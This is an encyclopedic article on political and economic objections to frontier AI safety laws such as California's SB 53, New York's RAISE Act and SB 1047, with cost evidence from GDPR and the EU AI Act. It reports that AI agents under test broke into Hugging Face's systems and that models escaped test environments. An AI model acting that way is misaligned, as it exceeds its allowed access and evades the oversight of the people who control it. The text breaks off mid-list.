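# Policy and Political Objections to AI Safety Regulation

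## The proposals and the people who object to them

Safety-motivated regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) aims to prevent advanced systems from causing large-scale harm through mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or the loss of human control over the systems themselves. A mostly separate body of law deals with harms people already face: biased decisions, fraud, job loss, danger to children and higher electricity bills. Most safety duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known.

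California enacted the first American statute of this kind in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politicians then began to discuss much stronger measures, including giving the state the power to shut down a model.

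The proposals differ mainly in how strict they are. From least to most strict, they are voluntary company commitments, published safety plans and incident reports, independent audits, model blocking (a government power to stop the release or use of a particular model), and slowing or halting frontier AI development. A person can support one of these and oppose the next, so "for or against regulation" is usually too coarse to describe anyone's position.

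### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. As the law firm Crowell & Moring sets out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has four layers, and each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems
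- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this

No regulator can enforce the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method; the companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. The accord does grant that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now, the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, and the vice president praised that approach on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super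 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Even voluntary arrangements have critics inside the industry. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before release. By August, Nolan (2026) was reporting in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about a federal rulebook that officials had not made public.

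### Published safety plans and incident reports

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) turns some promises of this kind into legal duties. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), begins with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

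The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, and its definition is narrow. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
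- by evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's trained parameters from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before each release, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

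Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks are protected from retaliation when they report a danger. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

Many objections to SB 53 and similar legislation assume a more intrusive law than this one. The state lists the subjects that a company's framework must cover, lets the company decide what to say about each, and then holds the company to its own document. It does not specify how safe a model must be, and it cannot stop a release. The reporting duty also has gaps. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company may not have to report an agent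 that breaks into another firm's computers but injures nobody.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) started out tougher and ended up close to California's law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the original bill as requiring safety protocols before release and annual safety reviews, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) puts the new maximum penalties at $1 million and $3 million.

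Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that the two states now have the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and created a new office with rulemaking power in its Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and that they share the administrative cost.

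### Independent audits

Under the laws of California and New York, the public mostly has to trust what developers say. Illinois went further with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It copies most of the California and New York duties and adds an annual independent third-party audit of each large frontier developer, the first such requirement in the country, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. In these "compliance audits", as the firm calls them, the auditor checks whether the developer meets its obligations but does not certify that its models are safe.

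Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements a year later. It also argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since no large developer will build separate models for different states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
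|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
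| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

There may not be enough competent auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, and the California State Assembly committee that analysed it delayed the requirement until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. OpenAI has proposed third-party audits as part of a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal reads like a list of obligations but is really a sequence in which the most important steps, including audits, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI does not state.

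Auditors' independence is also a problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the remark and one possible remedy, which is to have state officials, rather than the companies, assign the auditors.

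### Newsom's order and model blocking

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on AI on 18 September 2026. The first of its two parts speeds up two laws he had just signed: SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

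The second part told the agency to convene experts, consult the Office of Emergency Services and deliver recommendations by 16 November. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the four changes to state law that the experts had to consider:

- frontier developers would host an independent verification organisation on site, which would audit and evaluate them regularly
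- safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments would need outside verification
- frontier models would have a "kill switch", and an outside verifier would keep testing that it works
- critical safety incidents would include loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack

The order marked a change in Newsom's position. It revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). It did not require any company to install a kill switch, though at least one headline said California had mandated one.

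The November recommendations go further than the order. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces baseline standards that the state would set, mandatory outside testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives the clearest account of how a shutdown would work. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans lose control. A shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters adds that the power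 is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

None of this is law. The legislature would have to pass it, and members can introduce bills only from 7 December.

### Slowing or halting the frontier

One of the November recommendations would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike a shutdown order, which stops a single system, a cap would limit how fast a company can produce the next one.

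The best-known call for a general slowdown came from inside the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and "pacing the frontier" became the usual name for the idea. He proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that countries cooperate. A company can do only the first of these on its own. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic by giving such evaluators access like an employee's, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Embedding evaluators does not slow development, however. Industry coordination would have to do that, and so far nobody has made a binding commitment to it.

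Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants legislation. He thinks the minimum is to slow the race while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. He thinks the Congress elected in November 2026 could find 60 Senate votes for an AI bill, but doubts it has the 67 votes there and 290 in the House needed to override a Trump veto. He therefore wants California to act as a stopgap.

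The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that governments agree to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can continue safely. People would keep access to current, safe applications.

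### Who objects

The groups below have different quarrels with these proposals, and one of them thinks the weaker measures ask too little.

| Objectors | What they resist most | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Audit and blocking rules that differ from state to state | One federal rule would be cheaper and clearer |
| Investors and start-ups | Mandatory duties that could reach small firms | Fixed costs of compliance favour the giants |
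| Libertarians | Mandates beyond transparency | The technology outruns the rules, and existing law covers real harm |
| Civil liberties groups | Model blocking and close monitoring | Governments would misuse the power, and present harms get less attention |
| Economic left | Voluntary accords and plans that companies write | The companies keep control while workers and consumers pay |
| National-security conservatives | A slowed or halted frontier | China would overtake the United States |

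These are typical positions, and there are many exceptions. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the more modest proposals. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, welcomed Newsom's order as the start of a needed conversation. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) wrote that the most immediate concerns are harms already under way, such as biased algorithms in employment, rather than "sci-fi scenarios" about rogue superintelligence.

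Party affiliation is also a poor guide to who objects to regulation. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and Wiblin counts the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the leaders of the push for federal action. But in September Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by claiming that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that new guardrails would put the US lead over China at risk.

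### Early predictions of the opposition

Some writers expected this kind of fight long before there was a bill. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society that talks itself out of caution. In his scenario, earlier alarms have proved false, and more capable systems seem to cause fewer accidents. Large industries have a stake in going ahead, and governments see AI as the key to economic competitiveness and military security. Nobody has to lie for the warnings to be dismissed, because experience and interest both favor continuing.

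Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that there was a substantial chance corporations would promote scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to avoid regulation. He compared this to tobacco companies promoting doubt about the dangers of smoking. He distinguished doubts about whether anyone will build superintelligence, whether it would be catastrophic, and whether it deserves attention now. He judged that most of this scepticism was honest intellectual debate at the time.

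The record so far partly fits each of them. Bostrom's point about national rivalry closely matches Trump's argument. The falling accident rate Bostrom described does not match 2026, when Newsom's office could cite dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Baum's mechanism required companies to spread doubt about the danger, but in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. This suggests that the leading firms did not choose open denial, though it does not refute Baum, since a company can concede the danger in an essay and still pay people to fight a bill.

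In a newer prediction, Wiblin expects that after the next serious incident, lawmakers who know less about AI will join the debate, the public will take a much larger part in it, and interfering with AI companies will become popular in its own right. He guesses the slogan will be "ban superintelligence".

### Three forms of objection

Baum wrote about scepticism towards the danger itself. Much of the opposition to actual bills accepts some danger and attacks the bill, and a little arithmetic shows where the disagreements can lie. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without a rule, *q* the probability with it, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* everything the rule costs. Then, on a simple expected-value view, the rule is worth having if

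(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

An objector can deny the danger, holding that *p* or *L* is small, or deny that the rule reduces it, holding that *q* is about the same as *p*. An objector can also grant both the danger and the reduction but claim that the rule costs more than it saves.

Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The rule is then worth $10 million a year, and an annual compliance bill of $50 million would outweigh that benefit. If the loss *L* is human extinction, almost no compliance bill is large enough to outweigh the benefit. This is one reason why people who take existential risk seriously (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) are hard to persuade with cost estimates, and why their opponents so often dispute the probability *p* instead.

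Each form of objection calls for different evidence. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about the danger, but it does little to show that published safety plans would reduce that danger, and SB 53 was already in force when the attack happened. AEI questions whether prescriptive rules work, since it says they cannot keep up with the technology, and more alarming incidents would not resolve that doubt. Hochul's complaint about vague duties was mostly about cost, and lawmakers could address it by redrafting those duties.

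Real objections often mix the forms. When Trump claims that existing powers are enough, he denies that a new rule would further reduce the danger. His argument about China can mean that the rule would make the United States lose power and wealth. It can also mean that a slowdown at home would give the lead to a less careful developer abroad, in which case *q* is larger than *p* and the rule makes a catastrophe more likely. Better American safety testing would not answer the first version. The second depends largely on how careful Chinese developers are and how far behind they would otherwise be.

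## The argument that safety rules slow innovation

In the inequality above, *C* stands for everything a rule costs. Opponents of AI bills usually describe that cost as lost innovation, a word that runs together four different things:

- compliance spending: the staff, lawyers, auditors and tests a company pays for because of the rule
- delay: the weeks or months a finished model waits for a test, a report or an approval
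- projects never begun: the models, products and companies nobody starts because the expected return has fallen
- late benefits: the cures, cheaper services and other gains that reach the public later than they would have

The simplest argument is that money spent on compliance is not spent on research. This applies only to spending the company would not have chosen anyway. If a developer already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a rule requiring those tests adds only the cost of the extra documentation.

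Delay can cost a company much more than paperwork does. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month for twelve months, until its successor replaces it. If the model comes out a month late and the successor still arrives on time, the company loses $100 million, about 8% of what the model would have earned. Society loses less, because most customers keep using the older model or buy a rival's.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a study of mobile apps by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), gives the clearest account of how rules prevent projects from starting. A developer starts an app if its expected revenue *r* is larger than its development cost *K*. A new rule raises the cost to *K*′ and may also cut revenue by Δ, so the developer now needs *r* − Δ > *K*′. Every project with expected revenue between *K* and *K*′ + Δ is never started. If developers could predict success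 perfectly, these would be the weakest projects and few people would miss them. But if nobody can predict success, a rule that prevents 20% of new projects will eventually prevent about 20% of the successful ones as well.

The argument about late benefits concerns losses to the public. If a technology would bring society *B* a year, a delay of *t* years permanently loses roughly *B* × *t*. In a hypothetical case, a one-month delay to something worth $100 billion a year loses about $8 billion. If the rule guards against a $10 trillion disaster, it has to cut the probability of that disaster by about 0.08 percentage points to justify the delay. *B* should include only what the new model adds to the ones people already have. People who expect enormous benefits usually do so because they think AI will become very powerful, which tends to raise the possible loss *L* too.

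### Fixed costs and revenue thresholds

Start-ups and their investors mostly complain about fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every developer the same $2 million a year. That is 20% of a $10 million budget and 0.2% of a $1 billion budget. The small company might have to drop a project or lay off a fifth of its staff, while the large one would hardly be affected. Such a rule would protect large companies from competition, even if nobody intended it to.

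Now exempt every company with revenue below $500 million, the line that California's SB 53 uses for its heavier duties. The company with the $10 million budget pays nothing. A company just over the line pays 0.4% of its revenue. Most of the complaint about small firms is gone, but some of it survives:

- A company near the line has a reason to stay below it.
- A small lab that a large company controls gets no relief, since affiliates' revenue counts.
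- Smaller frontier developers still owe a transparency report, though that is a small burden for a company that can afford the computing power, which costs tens of millions of dollars at least.
- Large customers may ask small suppliers for the same documents that the law requires from large ones.

A revenue threshold also does nothing to reduce delay at the largest companies. If those companies produce most of the progress, a rule that slows them delays the benefits for everyone. A threshold therefore addresses the objection that regulation will crush start-ups, but not the objection that it will slow frontier AI development.

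### French firms with just under 50 employees

The best evidence that thresholds discourage growth comes from French labour law. When a firm reaches 50 employees, it must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this jump in costs to study how regulation affects innovation, as measured by patents. The sample contained 182,347 firms, according to IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*.

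They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so they ran a stronger test on firms whose export markets grew for reasons outside the firms' control. Such firms normally innovate more, since a bigger market makes a new product worth more. Firms just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because growing would have subjected them to the new duties.

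Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these patterns. In the model, the regulation works like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduces innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The welfare loss equals at least 2.2% of consumption, roughly double the estimates from earlier studies that ignored innovation. Most of the damage comes from firms above a certain size innovating less, and some comes from firms staying small.

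The damage was confined to incremental patents. A firm about to cross the threshold seems to prefer a big project that would take it well past to a small one that would leave it just over. Aghion and his two colleagues also measured only the costs, and they say in their own summary that the rules could still bring net benefits if people value job security highly enough.

The mechanism should apply to AI companies too, but probably to very few of them. At the same $2 million cost, a company that keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue would give up growth to avoid the law only if its revenue would otherwise land between $500 million and $510 million. Above $510 million, the extra profit exceeds the cost. The French duties also apply to ordinary firms throughout the economy, many of them with thin margins, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. The French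 result will matter a lot more if safety duties later become much more expensive or the threshold falls to $20 million.

### Apps and websites after GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that over a third of available apps left the store when the law took effect. The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much, which suggests that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand and entry to estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the value consumers got from apps by 32%.

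They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who had stayed in business, so it may understate the effect.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the exit figure is probably too high because Google was carrying out its first large-scale removal of outdated apps in the store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March, weeks before GDPR took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps before the law and about a tenth over the quarters after it. App downloads on Google's store rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018.

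This criticism weakens the finding on exit much more than the finding on entry. By late 2018 the number of new apps had also fallen by half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. The estimated loss to consumers also depends mainly on the finding on entry. But GDPR applies to any app that handles data from people in the EU, wherever the developer is, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. Something else could have reduced entry on both stores.

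A second study looked at the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers. Sites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook.

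By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but in advertising, sites still used 6% fewer suppliers and the market was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites' use of suppliers had been growing for years, so even at its old level it may have been lower than it would have been without the law. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, and some websites may have stopped worrying about them.

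GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, and it restricts a common way of making money. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. SB 53 covers very few companies and doesn't restrict their business models, so a 47% fall in entry would be a poor forecast of its effect. Market concentration is a more plausible worry, because a cautious bank or hospital might choose a large AI supplier for its published safety framework and big legal department, even though the law doesn't require smaller suppliers to have either.

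### The estimates for the EU AI Act and the delay

People on both sides of the debate cite cost estimates for the EU's AI Act, a much broader law that mainly regulates particular uses of AI. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the draft law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The report's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small or mid-sized firm deploying a "high-risk" system would face costs of up to €400,000. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson) calls the think tank a high-profile US lobbyist, but also criticises the European Commission's own estimates.

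Mueller's numbers came from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had helped write for the Commission. CEPS objected strongly. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) says he seems to have taken the study's estimate that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system and applied it to all AI investment in Europe. The Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10% of the total. Even for those systems, the 17% applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements.

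Correcting for coverage alone reduces the €31 billion figure to €3.1 billion over five years at 10% coverage, or to about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion across the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. Mueller also estimated that 35% of the economy by value was in high-risk sectors, which by the same arithmetic would give about €11 billion. CEPS replied that the Act regulates specific applications, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

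The dispute over small firms was about quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard. CEPS had estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and that maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. It suspected that the €400,000 was the top figure plus a year's maintenance. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended including this cost, while Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. Both could be right about different companies, since a medical device maker probably has a quality system and a five-person start-up probably does not.

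These are all estimates of compliance spending. ITIF's (2021) summary says the €31 billion excludes deterred investment, slower digitisation and founders who move abroad, because the analysis could not quantify them. The most quoted number in the debate about innovation therefore does not measure projects never begun or delayed benefits.

The cost argument still had a large effect. The high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces this package to the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which argued that accumulating regulation raises compliance costs and keeps new firms out of markets. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* called for postponement and cited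 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that complying with the AI Act would cost €3.3 billion a year, though its headline still used Mueller's €31 billion figure.

The Commission's own reasoning, available on IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments, was narrower. Countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law, and the technical standards for complying with it did not exist yet. The Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. A company that has to guess what a regulator will accept may pay for work it later has to redo. This is a good argument for waiting until the standards are ready, but it has little bearing on whether the duties are worth having.

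Under the proposal, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, according to Mondaq. The final law instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), less than a week before the original deadline. The proposal also extended simplified quality management rules from the very smallest firms to small and medium-sized companies. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes this as a response to the heavy burden that start-ups faced from their first day.

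The savings, like the costs, are disputed. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims that the whole digital package, of which the AI changes are one part, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and objects that nobody comprehensively assessed the effects.

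Most of the postponed duties deal with everyday harms such as unfair hiring decisions. The AI Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The postponement therefore shows how politically powerful the cost argument is, but it is weak evidence about what frontier safety rules cost.

### SB 1047

The biggest fight over innovation and frontier AI was about Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and the California legislature passed in August 2024. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that they were "very concerned" about the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow progress and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.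 The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that it would hurt open-source developers, university researchers and small companies.

The bill's final text was narrower than many of these warnings suggest. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that modified such a model took on the duties only if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill normally did not cover start-ups building products on someone else's model, and it covered almost no universities.

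For the few developers it did cover, the bill was considerably stricter than SB 53. They had to:

- write and follow a safety and security protocol before training began
- be able to shut down the model and any modified versions they controlled
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
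- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

The attorney general could sue, and the penalty for a violation that caused serious harm could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations.

The opponents' best argument concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The original developer's duty of reasonable care extended to altered versions unless somebody had spent more than $10 million on the changes. A company that publishes its parameters cannot monitor what thousands of strangers do with them. It might reasonably have decided to stop publishing, and then even the start-ups and universities that the cost threshold exempted from the bill would have lost a free model. Supporters could answer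 that the duty covered only very large harms and required reasonable care, not a guarantee. But no court had decided what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so companies could not easily estimate what compliance would cost.

The industry was divided over the bill. Anthropic opposed an early version but wrote after amendments that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. AI Now Institute points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" only fifteen months before his company lobbied against the bill. Calling for regulation in general and then opposing a particular bill is not necessarily inconsistent, but it shows that the general call commits a company to very little.

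Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but his main objection was to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting.

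Supporters of SB 1047 answered the cost objection by pointing to how few companies it covered, and the governor then gave that narrow coverage as a reason to reject it. Anyone drafting such a law faces this tradeoff, because raising the threshold lowers the cost *C* in the earlier inequality but raises the remaining risk *q* by leaving more of the dangerous models outside the law. How good the trade is depends on whether the worst risks come from the largest models.

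### Costs since SB 53

Because of the veto, nobody found out whether SB 1047 would have driven companies out of California. SB 53, in force since January 2026, tests a weaker claim because it dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audit and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

SB 53 does not require companies to report what compliance costs them, so outsiders have to estimate the cost from the duties it imposes. If writing and maintaining a safety framework cost ten times the top CEPS figure for a quality management system, or €3.3 million, that would still be less than 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a small fraction of 1% for the biggest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so the law added less to their costs than it would for a company starting from nothing. These bounds are rough,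 and the real costs could be higher if lawyers insist on reviewing every model change, or if companies avoid writing down problems that the state could later use against them.

A developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the law itself delays a release only by the time it takes to prepare the report. That could change if the legislature adopts the November recommendations, because mandatory outside testing throughout development would make a company's release date depend on the testers' schedules.

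Eleven months is too short to judge whether SB 53 has prevented projects or delayed benefits. A model takes many months to plan and train, and investors who decide against funding a lab rarely announce it. The law also applies to every frontier developer that does business in California, wherever it is based, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar companies. The same problem made GDPR hard to study.

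### Trust and the backfiring model

Supporters of regulation also argue that rules can increase demand. A hospital usually cannot judge whether an AI system is safe, so it may put off buying one. If a law requires developers to test their systems and disclose the results, and the hospital believes the law is enforced, it has a reason to buy, and some of the benefits of AI would come sooner.

This is plausible, but it depends on the rule covering the risks buyers worry about. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scheduling tool worries about errors and leaked patient records. A report on the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers will not reassure the hospital much about its records. The GDPR studies do not settle the question either, because their figures on apps, suppliers and usage do not separate the effect of greater trust from that of higher costs.

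Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, build a link between safety and demand into a mathematical model. A general-purpose developer first brings a system to safety level *s*₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and can raise safety further to *s*₁. The more safety the final product has, the more revenue it earns, and the two companies split that revenue. If the developer's share is δ, the profits in the simplest version are

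developer: δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

where *r* is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. A regulator can impose a minimum safety level on either company or on both. The table uses numbers from the paper's own examples, with *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal to 1. The profits assume, for simplicity, that the companies split revenue equally.

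| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves it all to the specialist. The specialist still makes a tiny profit and stays in the market. The final product is slightly less safe than it would be with no rule, and the developer makes more money.

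In the third row, both companies earn more than they did without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. A non-binding agreement could not have achieved this. Once the developer has reached 0.5, the specialist does better by stopping at 0.75, which would give it a profit of 0.313 and leave the developer with only 0.125. The developer expects this and invests less from the start. A binding rule prevents the specialist from stopping there, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

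They prove that both effects occur in the simple version of the model whenever the companies share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. The results rest on several assumptions:

- Customers pay more for a safer product.
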